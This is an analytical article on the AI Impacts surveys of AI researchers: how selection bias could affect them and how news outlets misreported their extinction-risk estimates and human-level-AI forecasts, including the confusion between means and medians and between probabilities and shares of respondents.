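When the 2022 results came out, hardly anyone had evidence on whether selection bias had affected them. Markus Anderljung, who had worked on a similar survey in 2019, noticed that the new survey prominently featured the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. He asked whether the logo had affected who took part. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *2022 AI expert survey results*, replied for AI Impacts that he didn't think the team had data on selection bias. Anderljung suggested comparing public details about non-respondents and respondents, as his own team had done. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was possible but said it couldn't isolate the effect of a logo.

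Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitation in 2022, including Oxford, MIRI, AI Impacts and none at all. All got similar response rates. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. Similar rates also don't show that similar people responded. A MIRI logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the total.

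The evidence for 2023 is much better. As Anderljung had suggested, AI Impacts used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't.

| Group | Participation in 2023 | Opinions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | same 5% median for extinction as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
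| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as average | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of everyone |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as average | median of 10% for extinction among those who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% for Europe and North America |

These differences in participation are large, but they have little effect on the results. Women were about one in ten of the respondents but about one in seven of the people AI Impacts invited. Even if no woman had given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance, correcting for this gap would lower the overall share only from 38% to 36%. The shortage of researchers from Asia probably made the survey slightly understate researchers' concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes this group as people in Asia, while the FAQ describes them as people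 who did their undergraduate degrees there, so the match with the opinion data may not be exact.

The figures for highly cited authors are relevant to a complaint by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who checked the 2022 claim), who ignored an invitation in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes her as saying that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who ask her to do more work, and that surveys like this probably attract "more junior people". She was right about who responds, but senior respondents mostly gave similar answers to junior ones. The clearest exception is people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. Of these, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

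This covers only characteristics that someone can look up. Two men of the same age at the same university can have very different opinions about AI, and those opinions could determine which of them opens the email.

### Did worried people volunteer?

The invitation didn't mention risk, but it wasn't completely neutral, because it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which by then were famous for their extinction figures. Grace thinks few people recognised her group, AI Impacts. She points out that in 2016, when almost nobody had heard of it, the response rate was somewhat higher and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%.

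Some people did look at the questions before deciding whether to answer. The 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything could see at most three pages. Only the third mentioned extinction, so many of them probably left before reaching it. If all 492 left because of that page, and all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share at or above 10% among everyone who opened the survey would be 32% instead of 38%.

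AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Researchers who work on preventing AI catastrophes would nearly all choose it, so they can't be more than about a tenth of the sample. If everyone in that tenth had given 10% or more, removing them would lower the share from 38% to 31%. That is a noticeable drop, but it leaves many worried researchers with no special interest in the topic.

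The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little", meaning they had at most discussed it a few times. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. So the 5% median doesn't depend on the respondents who were most interested in the subject.

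These medians are safer to quote than another comparison in the same paper, which reports that 34% of those who had thought little, and 71% of those who had thought a lot, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Given the paper's group sizes and the overall share of 38%, only about 3% of the people in between could have given that answer. At least one of those two percentages is probably wrong.

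Even the medians don't settle whether the sample is biased. Someone who considers human extinction from AI to be science fiction has probably not thought much about it either, and may be less likely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about the future of AI. The respondents who had thought little about it were still willing to take the survey. Their answers are good evidence against bias from activists flooding the survey, but weaker evidence against bias from bored or irritated sceptics staying away.

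In 2024, AI Impacts tried to find out about the sceptics by giving people a link where they could quickly explain why they didn't want to take part. Of the tens of thousands of people invited, 12 used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions, saying that they didn't want to help a campaign to slow down AI, or that long-term risks were taking attention away from "systemic problems". Grace notes that this suggests something like 10% of non-respondents stay away for such reasons, though she thinks that unlikely. If it were true of 2023, and all of those people would have answered below 10%, the 38% would fall to about 35%. But 12 self-selected people are not a good basis for an estimate.

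### Paying people who said no

In its FAQ, AI Impacts suggests a better test, paying some respondents much more than the $50 it offered in 2023 to see what difference it makes. The team could choose a few hundred people at random from its list and offer them $500 each. If 70% of them accepted, the widest possible range for that group would be 30 percentage points instead of 85. The team could also see whether the people who would have ignored an offer of $50 are less worried than the usual respondents. Grace puts the cost of paying respondents at about $100,000, which would be enough for 200 people at the higher rate. With 200 answers, the ordinary margin of error would be about seven points, so the test would detect only a large bias. It might still leave out people who refuse on principle.

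An easier check is to compare early answers with late ones. AI Impacts sent four reminders in 2023, and people who responded only after the last one are probably more like non-respondents than first-day respondents are. If worry fell steadily from the early answers to the late ones, that would suggest that non-respondents are less worried than respondents. The team could also email non-respondents a single question that takes ten seconds to answer.

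The comparison with non-respondents, the near-complete finishing rate and the answers from people who had thought little about AI all come from a survey taken a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. They make it more likely that the 2022 respondents were reasonably typical, but they can't confirm or refute the 2022 figures, which are behind the famous claim. If the people who ignored the 2022 invitation were paid to answer now, their answers would reflect what they think today, after years of news about AI.

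## How did the press report the 2023 survey?

Most outlets reported that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. That is roughly the median answer, but answers varied widely. On the question that all respondents received, about 42% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave it 10% or more. Reporters presented this range of opinion as an agreed estimate, and some also misstated whose estimate it was or what event it referred to.

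### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts released the results in early January 2024 in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. These are the 2,778 respondents' answers about catastrophe.

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at or above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
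| Loss-of-control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year question | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Both questions have a median answer of 5%, but their means are hard to reconcile. The 1,321 people who answered the question about extinction or similar disempowerment gave it an average of 16.2%. Everyone also got the outcome question, so if those people resembled the rest of the sample, they put only about 9% on all extremely bad outcomes together. The answers could be consistent if many of them think that disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad, or that AI could destroy humanity before it reaches HLMI. The layout of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes sees the four alternatives, while someone answering the extinction question sees only one empty box. A reporter who looked only at the medians could not have noticed the discrepancy.

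The hundred-year limit made less difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, within the margin of error of about 2.1. It lowered the share of answers at or above 10% by six points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Most respondents who worry about extinction seem to have the next century in mind, though some may have overlooked the limit.

The same respondents were also fairly hopeful. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Being in this group doesn't require much optimism. Someone who puts 30% on the two good outcomes, 25% on the two bad ones and 45% on "more or less neutral" would count. Among these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

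### One estimate from "scientists"

Much of the coverage followed a New Scientist article rather than the paper. The article's headline was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". OODA Loop, a site about technology and security, reproduced the headline and part of the text, and The Independent put the headline on a video. At least three American outlets credited New Scientist or reprinted what Grace had told the magazine. Two of them also described her as a researcher at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, although the paper lists her under AI Impacts.

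Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, is nearly the same. It reads as if the researchers had worked out the odds together. In fact, at least half of the researchers asked put the chance of extinction, or of something similarly severe and permanent, at 5% or more.

Gizmodo's first sentence gives 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but AI Impacts asked a separate question about losing control, and the median answer was 10%. Further down, Gizmodo captioned one of the paper's charts "Some researchers gave at least a 10% chance" of this happening, when 51% of the people who answered did.

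Gizmodo also reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero possibility". The threshold was 5%, so the figure leaves out optimists who answered 1% or 2%. All of these mistakes make researchers sound less worried than they were, though the article's headline was meant to be alarming.

### Leaving out "at least"

Other outlets based their stories on a different figure, the 57.8% of respondents who answered the outcome question by giving an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. This figure appeared in FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024), the New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* and Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*. The head count in BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* also seems to come from it.

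| Outlet | What it wrote | A correct version |
|---|---|---|
| New York Post | 58% "believe that there is a 5% chance" | 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more |
| BroBible | "over 1,500" researchers say there is "a 5 percent chance" | about 1,560 researchers gave 5% or more, and about 1,030 of them gave 10% or more |
| Semafor | nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences" | 58% gave at least 5%; people who answered 2% also think it could |
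| FOX 9 | "AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction" | 58% think the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 5%, and 42% think it is lower |

About two thirds of the researchers reported as saying 5% had said 10% or more, so cutting "at least" from "at least 5%" made them sound much less worried than they were.

In its headline, FOX 9 used "at least" to describe the risk itself instead of the answers that a majority of respondents gave, so it looks as if scientists have established that the danger can't be below 5%. In the article, FOX 9 dropped the words and wrote that almost 58% of respondents "said there's a 5% chance".

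Grace and colleagues made a smaller mistake of this kind themselves. Their chart is labeled "10% or higher", but their text describes the same people (41.2% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question) as having given a "greater than 10%" chance. The text can't be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%. On that question, 340 of 661 people (51.4%) answered 10% or higher. If all 340 had answered more than 10%, the median would have been more than 10% too. At least ten of them must have answered exactly 10%, and probably far more did, since 10% is a convenient number to type.

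The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* still contains the slip, and other writers have repeated it. Felton (2024) quoted the sentence unchanged in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, written for the website IFLScience. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), an academic paper, also uses "greater than", reporting that "roughly 40%" of respondents saw a ">10% chance of catastrophic outcomes".

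### The optimists' figure, applied to everyone

The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* gives a different percentage, reporting that "48 per cent of participants" thought there was a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes.

The 48% figure is in the paper, but it covers only the optimists. Among all participants, the share was 57.8%. The abstract probably caused the confusion. In a single sentence, Grace and colleagues report that 68% of participants were optimistic and give the 48% for those optimists, but they don't mention the 57.8% until the results section. A journalist who read only the abstract would have seen the 48% next to "at least a 5% chance" and could easily have taken it to cover all participants.

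The error understated concern by about ten points, because the optimists were the less worried part of the sample. It also hid that nearly four in five of the participants who weren't optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48.4% of the optimists. Optimists who gave at least 5% made up 33% of all participants (48.4% of 68.3%), so the other 25% of participants who gave at least 5% must have come from the 32% who weren't optimists.

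### A probability mistaken for a number of people

Someone who sees "5%" in a headline can easily mistake the median probability of extinction for the share of researchers who worry about it, because both are percentages from the same survey. That misreading makes the worried researchers look like a fringe of one in 20.

How many respondents count as "worried" depends on the probability chosen as the threshold. On the outcome question, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. Even at the 25% threshold, the share is about twice the "5% of researchers" figure.

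### Extinction, or something nearly as bad

The general extinction question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, but reporters often mentioned only extinction. IT Brew, a trade publication, gave 5% as the estimate for "future AI advances causing human extinction", which matches the question's cause exactly but leaves out disempowerment. Gizmodo and Semafor also described the outcome only as wiping out humanity.

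An article based on the 58% needs a different qualification, because the outcome question covers anything "extremely bad" and doesn't mention disempowerment. The New York Post's wording, "human extinction or other catastrophic outcomes", was fairly good. FOX 9 used a similar phrase, "human extinction and other AI related outcomes", but taken literally it includes good outcomes too.

Leaving out disempowerment changes what readers picture. The 5% could include a future in which people are alive and fed but machines have permanently taken every important decision away from them. Few readers would imagine that future after reading that AI could wipe out humanity.

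### Reports that were right, or nearly

A short article could report the numbers correctly. Scientific American, in one of the most critical articles about the survey, did so in one sentence, "Half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more", after a sentence that included disempowerment. The headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is less careful. The article quotes researchers who suspect that the survey was biased towards alarm, which is a weaker claim than the headline's.

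The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) is also mostly accurate about risk. It reported that a majority of respondents saw "a 5% or greater chance" of an extinction-level event. Unlike nearly every other report, it also made clear that the estimate was conditional on AI becoming smarter than humans, which reports should include because it is part of the outcome question. But "extinction-level event" is too narrow a paraphrase of "extremely bad".

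In stories about the exact percentage, the Washington Examiner, the New York Post and OODA Loop all reprinted Grace's comment to New Scientist that a general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage risk".

Kelsey Piper's article for Vox also went out as a newsletter, which a blog reposted as *expert survey on ai risk* (2024). Piper gives more background than the other journalists, including the fact that 25% of respondents in 2022 answered 0%. She concludes that researchers are "radically unsure" whether advanced AI will be amazing or catastrophic, which fits the data better than any headline about 5%.

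Piper makes one clear mistake. In describing a chart of the answers to the outcome question, she writes that most respondents consider both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes "probable". "Possible" would have been correct, since 64% gave both outcomes a chance above zero, but the medians were 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad. The two outcomes exclude each other, so they can't both be probable in the usual sense of the word. The reposted newsletter has no correction at the end, although a copy wouldn't include any change that Vox later made to its own page.

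Piper also reports that answers about extinction stayed in the "5-10 percent range" no matter how AI Impacts asked the question. This is true of the medians, but the means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14% to 19%.

### Should reporters use the mean or the median?

For the general extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, more than three times as high. Felton wrongly called the 5% the "mean prediction", both for this question and for the hundred-year one. IT Brew called it an "average estimate", which is partly defensible because statisticians count the median as a kind of average, but most readers will assume it refers to the mean.

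The gap arises because a probability can't go below zero, so an answer can be at most 16 points below a mean of 16% but up to 84 points above it. If 87 out of 100 people answered 5% and the other 13 answered 90%, the median would be 5% and the mean about 16%.

The real answers were less lopsided than that. The lower half of respondents gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, which means that three quarters of respondents gave no more than 24%. For the mean to reach 16.2%, the most worried quarter must have given at least 31% on average. The high mean therefore reflects a sizeable minority who think the danger is very serious, rather than a few outliers.

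The mean, 16%, suits people who want to stress the danger, and the median, 5%, suits those who want to play it down. A 16% chance is about one in six, the odds in Russian roulette. IT Brew introduced the median with "Phew, experts only offered" 5%, but when it asked Grace whether 5% was good or bad news, she replied, "I think it's totally bad news."

There are reasonable arguments for reporting either figure. The median is the right number for describing what a typical AI researcher thinks, and it hardly changes if a few people misread the question, answer 90% as a joke, or answer 50% because they have no idea.

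The mean is better than the median for someone who wants to know how likely the disaster is and has no reason to trust one respondent more than another. If you adopted the estimate of a researcher picked at random, it would be 16.2% on average. The median would be the same whether the more worried half said 10% or 90%, so it doesn't reflect how worried they are.

AI Impacts uses this kind of averaging for its best-known dates. To forecast HLMI, the team fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and took the mean of the curves. Its forecast date of 2047 is therefore the year in which the respondents' mean probability reaches 50%. Taking the mean for the general extinction question gives 16%, not 5%. Journalists who reported both the 2047 date and the 5% risk were using two kinds of average, probably without knowing it.

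The main argument against the mean is that careless answers push it upwards. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. That works best when people are as likely to guess too low as too high, as with the weight of an ox. It works less well for probabilities near zero, because a researcher whose considered view is 1% can guess at most 1 point too low but can easily guess 20 points too high. If many respondents answered quickly, the mean probably overstates what they would say after some thought, and the median overstates it by less.

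Giving both numbers takes only a few more words. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives both, along with the full question and the number of respondents. One of its two authors is Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who had an obvious reason to quote only the 16.2%. He also had a reason to keep the figures low, since the paper contrasts them with the answers of the audience at his own talk, whose median before he spoke was about 50%.

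### How 14.4% reached a textbook

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) cited the mean for the hundred-year question, giving AI researchers' estimate in a 2023 survey as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk" over the next century. Both work at the French Center for AI Safety, and they intend the text as a chapter of an AI safety textbook.

Grey and Segerie give the correct number and time limit, and they correctly call the number a mean. But they leave out the median of 5%, so students learn only the higher of the two figures. They also leave out disempowerment and don't mention that the number comes from 655 people.

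For this sentence, the textbook chapter cites Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and a separate survey instead of the 2023 survey. Wikipedia's article on P(doom), a slang term for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, now gives both the mean and the median and includes disempowerment, all of which matches the AI Impacts data. Its footnote leads to Piper's article in Vox, which leads to AI Impacts' results page. Unless the Wikipedia article was less complete when the chapter came out in September 2025, the chapter left out the median and disempowerment when it drew on that article.

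The chapter's list of individual estimates is more misleading than the missing median. In the same sentence as the 14.4%, Grey and Segerie write that "individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty", and then list twelve people with their estimates. These are public statements by well-known figures, including Elon Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A reader could easily take them for answers to the survey. Nobody chose the twelve by a rule, and people with striking opinions are more likely to end up on such a list. If we take the middle of each range that Grey and Segerie give, the median of the twelve is 20%, four times the median of the 655 researchers.

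## How were forecasts of human-level AI reported?

Headlines usually gave a single year as the date when AI would overtake people, 2060 for the 2016 survey and 2047 for the 2023 survey. Each was the year in which researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance. Each survey also produced a date some 70 years later for something that sounds almost the same. Sceptics cite the finding that three quarters of AI researchers doubt that scaling up today's methods will produce human-level AI, which journalists have also exaggerated.

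### One survey, two dates

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. The 1,714 people who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when machines could do the same in every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

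*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports forecasts that put full automation later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in all three survey rounds. Yet machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
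| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they don't know what causes it. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expect a war or some other disaster to delay research would give later dates without that assumption, though they would have to expect a great deal of disruption to add 69 years. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

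The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, which includes their own work. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The 2016 answers had a similar oddity. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109.

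The survey doesn't show which date is better, so a writer can quote 2047 to make human-level AI sound close or 2116 to make it sound remote.

### How the answers become one curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution as closely as possible to the three points that each respondent gives, then averages the resulting curves to produce the combined forecast. The example below shows how this could work with three invented researchers.

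| Chance of HLMI | By 2027 | By 2047 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 24% | 90% | 99% |
| Second researcher | 4% | 45% | 90% |
| Third researcher | 2% | 15% | 51% |
| Combined forecast | 10% | 50% | 80% |

The combined forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, as in the 2023 survey. But only one of the three forecasters thinks HLMI is more likely than not by 2047, and none thinks so for 2027.

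*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls 2047 a "median estimate". The term is defensible if it means the midpoint of the combined curve, but it would be wrong to read 2047 as the median respondent's answer. In the invented example, that respondent gives a year slightly later than the curve's midpoint.

The gamma curve fitted to each respondent's answers always climbs towards 100%, so it implies that HLMI will eventually happen even when the respondent thinks it may never happen. This limitation of the method is hard to convey in a headline.

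The wording of the question also changes the forecast a lot. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and theirs reached 50% after 34 years. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it weights them equally. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 that made the news. The drop looks real, because it also appears when AI Impacts compares only people who gave years for fixed probabilities.

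Reporting a single date also hides disagreement between groups. In 2016, the combined forecast of respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. By 2023, the forecast of respondents from Asia was only 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

### From "50% chance" to "will"

Some of the trouble began with the researchers. In the abstract of their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, correctly gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at everything within 45 years and of automating all jobs within 120. But for individual activities they wrote that researchers "predict AI will outperform humans", followed by dates such as 2024 for translation and 2053 for surgery. These were 50% dates too. (The sentence is supposed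 to be about the next ten years, which makes 2053 an odd example.)

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* came 16th on the data company Altmetric's list of the most discussed articles of 2017. AI Business reported that the survey had "revealed" that AI will be able to beat people at everything by 2060, and mentioned only in the next paragraph that the chance was 50%. Digital Journal's headline, *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything*, also left out the 50%, which appeared only in the text. The article also said that robots would perform most surgery by 2053, but the researchers had estimated when AI could match a surgeon, not when hospitals would use it for most operations.

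By 6 June 2017, a blog at Utrecht University had dropped the probability entirely. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017) says that, "according to" New Scientist, AI researchers predict AI will outperform humans on every task around 2060. The blogger disagreed, arguing that there would surely still be some tasks at which AI did not outperform humans, but the combined forecast had itself given that outcome a 50% chance.

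The same mistake can make AI progress sound slower. On 28 June, Robotics Law Journal (2017) wrote that AI won't be better than humans at working in retail until 2031. But the forecast was a 50% chance by 2031, which means this is as likely to happen before then as after.

Reports on the 2023 survey mostly kept the percentages but left out other details. TIME's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, for example, gives 2047 as the year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving, but omits the 2116 date and the condition that science continues undisrupted.

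Pillay (2024), in *Katja Grace*, a profile for the same magazine that September, did keep the condition "if science keeps progressing smoothly". Pillay reported a 10% chance by 2027 and said this date was a decade earlier than in the previous survey, but it was two years earlier, down from 2029. The 50% date, which the profile doesn't mention, had moved by more than a decade.

In October 2025 the journal version of the survey led to more news stories. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described the survey as released "this month", although the answers were two years old. "Could" is also too weak for a 50% chance, since the same researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. PYMNTS did give the date for full automation, but explained it as a "long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation", even though AI Impacts had told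 both groups to consider only feasibility.

### Ten per cent of what?

A subtler error is to report an average probability as a share of respondents. Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy* reported as a key finding of the 2023 survey that "10% fear machines could surpass human capability in all tasks within three years". The 10% was the average probability across all respondents. In the invented example, the three people whose answers averaged 10% all thought HLMI unlikely by 2027. Later in the article, Computerworld correctly reported 2047 and 2116 as the dates for a 50% probability.

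The error makes it seem that a small group of researchers expects human-level AI almost immediately and that most don't. The same average could equally come from nearly all of them giving it a small chance of happening that soon.

TIME did report a head count. According to its article, 10% of respondents thought HLMI was at least as likely as not by 2030, while 18% didn't expect it until after 2100. Near the end, the article shortens the first figure to 10% of experts believing that AI "might" be able to do any human task by 2030. The share who thought it "might" should be much higher, because it would include everyone who gave 2030 a small chance.

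The share of experts who gave a date before a certain year is easy to confuse with the combined forecast's probability of human-level AI by that year, because the two can match at 50%. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reported that half of the experts in the 2022 survey gave a date before 2061, and the combined forecast from the same survey reached 50% in 2060. There is no reason to expect such a match at 10%.

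Severin Field makes the error in an academic paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where he writes of AI Impacts' survey that "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". He cites the paper on the 2023 survey, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The 2061 date comes from the 2016 survey. The 10% dates for HLMI in the three rounds were 2025, 2029 and 2027, so 2026 matches none of them. Field also describes the respondents as authors at NeurIPS, which was one of six venues.

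He then warns that survey results from just a few years ago may no longer be valid, and notes that ChatGPT changed researchers' views. The 2023 survey had measured such a change, but his mistake hides it, because a reader who sees 2061 would think that expectations hadn't moved since 2016.

### "AI researchers doubt AGI"

The sceptics' figure comes from a report that a panel of 24 researchers wrote for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 7 March 2025). The panel surveyed AAAI's wider community about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches", which means using more computing power and data, was "unlikely"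 or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Over half were in North America. The report's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). If a similar share chose the AGI questions, the 76% is a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people. Unlike AI Impacts' random assignment of questions, letting respondents choose means that people with strong opinions on a topic can select it, a bias AAAI warns about in its chapter on embodied AI.

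TechSpot stayed close to the survey question, reporting that 76% of respondents doubted that more computing power and data for current models would lead to AGI. The Decoder's headline described researchers as sceptical of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* also replaced the question's "current AI approaches" with language models. This substitution is fairly harmless, because someone who doubts all current approaches also doubts language models. But "scientists agree" overstates the result, since about a quarter of respondents did not express this doubt.

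The bigger change was that Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* made a scientific result sound like a verdict on the industry's spending. A system that falls well short of AGI can still be very profitable. Thomas Dietterich, who contributed to the AAAI report, told Live Science that many AI startups would probably fail but that some seemed likely to be "wildly successful".

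The AI scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had said that scaling up language models wouldn't lead to human-level AI. In *Startups and academics clash*, a story for the news agency AFP, Barfield (2025) wrote that this view "appears backed by a majority of academics in the field", but the majority was of the people who answered the survey. Gizmodo reported that "a panel of hundreds" of researchers had decided that the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way, which combines the panel of 24 with the survey's respondents.

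By May the result was being reported as a forecast. The *New York Times* cited it in an article that Slashdot shared under a headline about AGI being unlikely any time soon. But the 76% figure comes from a question about scaling, not about when AGI will arrive. A researcher who thinks that AGI needs one new idea, and that somebody will have it by 2030, would answer "very unlikely" to that question while expecting AGI sooner than the 2023 survey's combined forecast.

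Researchers who doubt that scaling will lead to AGI can still be concerned about its risks. Only 27% of the 111 experts in Field's survey agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who served on the AAAI panel, told Live Science that current methods have fundamental limits. He had also told TIME that governments needed to act so that people learn to make AI safe before it becomes too powerful to control.

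### How have the dates held up?

Nobody can score the 2047 forecast yet. The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, which was the likely outcome under that forecast. Experts have a track record of forecasting smaller milestones but, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, they have none on AGI itself.

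In 2017, Robotics Law Journal mistakenly treated a survey forecast about the board game Go as already wrong. Researchers had expected AI to beat people at Go by about 2027 if it was limited to as many practice games as a human player gets. Google's DeepMind had already built a system that beat people, but it had played vastly more games than that.

When the forecasts were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of writing high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots were writing decent ones by 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander was still impressed by the forecasts, joking that nobody had foreseen the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked.

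Experts' forecasts about AI and hard mathematics have differed too widely to support a single conclusion. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Two years later the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less.

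*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, panel members raised their expectations of the impact AI will have by 2040. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of AI forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd said he had also underestimated it. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

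These were short-range forecasts, so they don't show that 2047 is too late for HLMI, which requires machines to beat people at everything, including physical work. The AAAI result is even harder to score, because nobody specified which approaches counted as "current" in early 2025. Some of the evidence journalists offered for it is now out of date, though. Live Science mentioned that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released it in August 2025 and had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026.

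## Which "expert" figures came from other groups?

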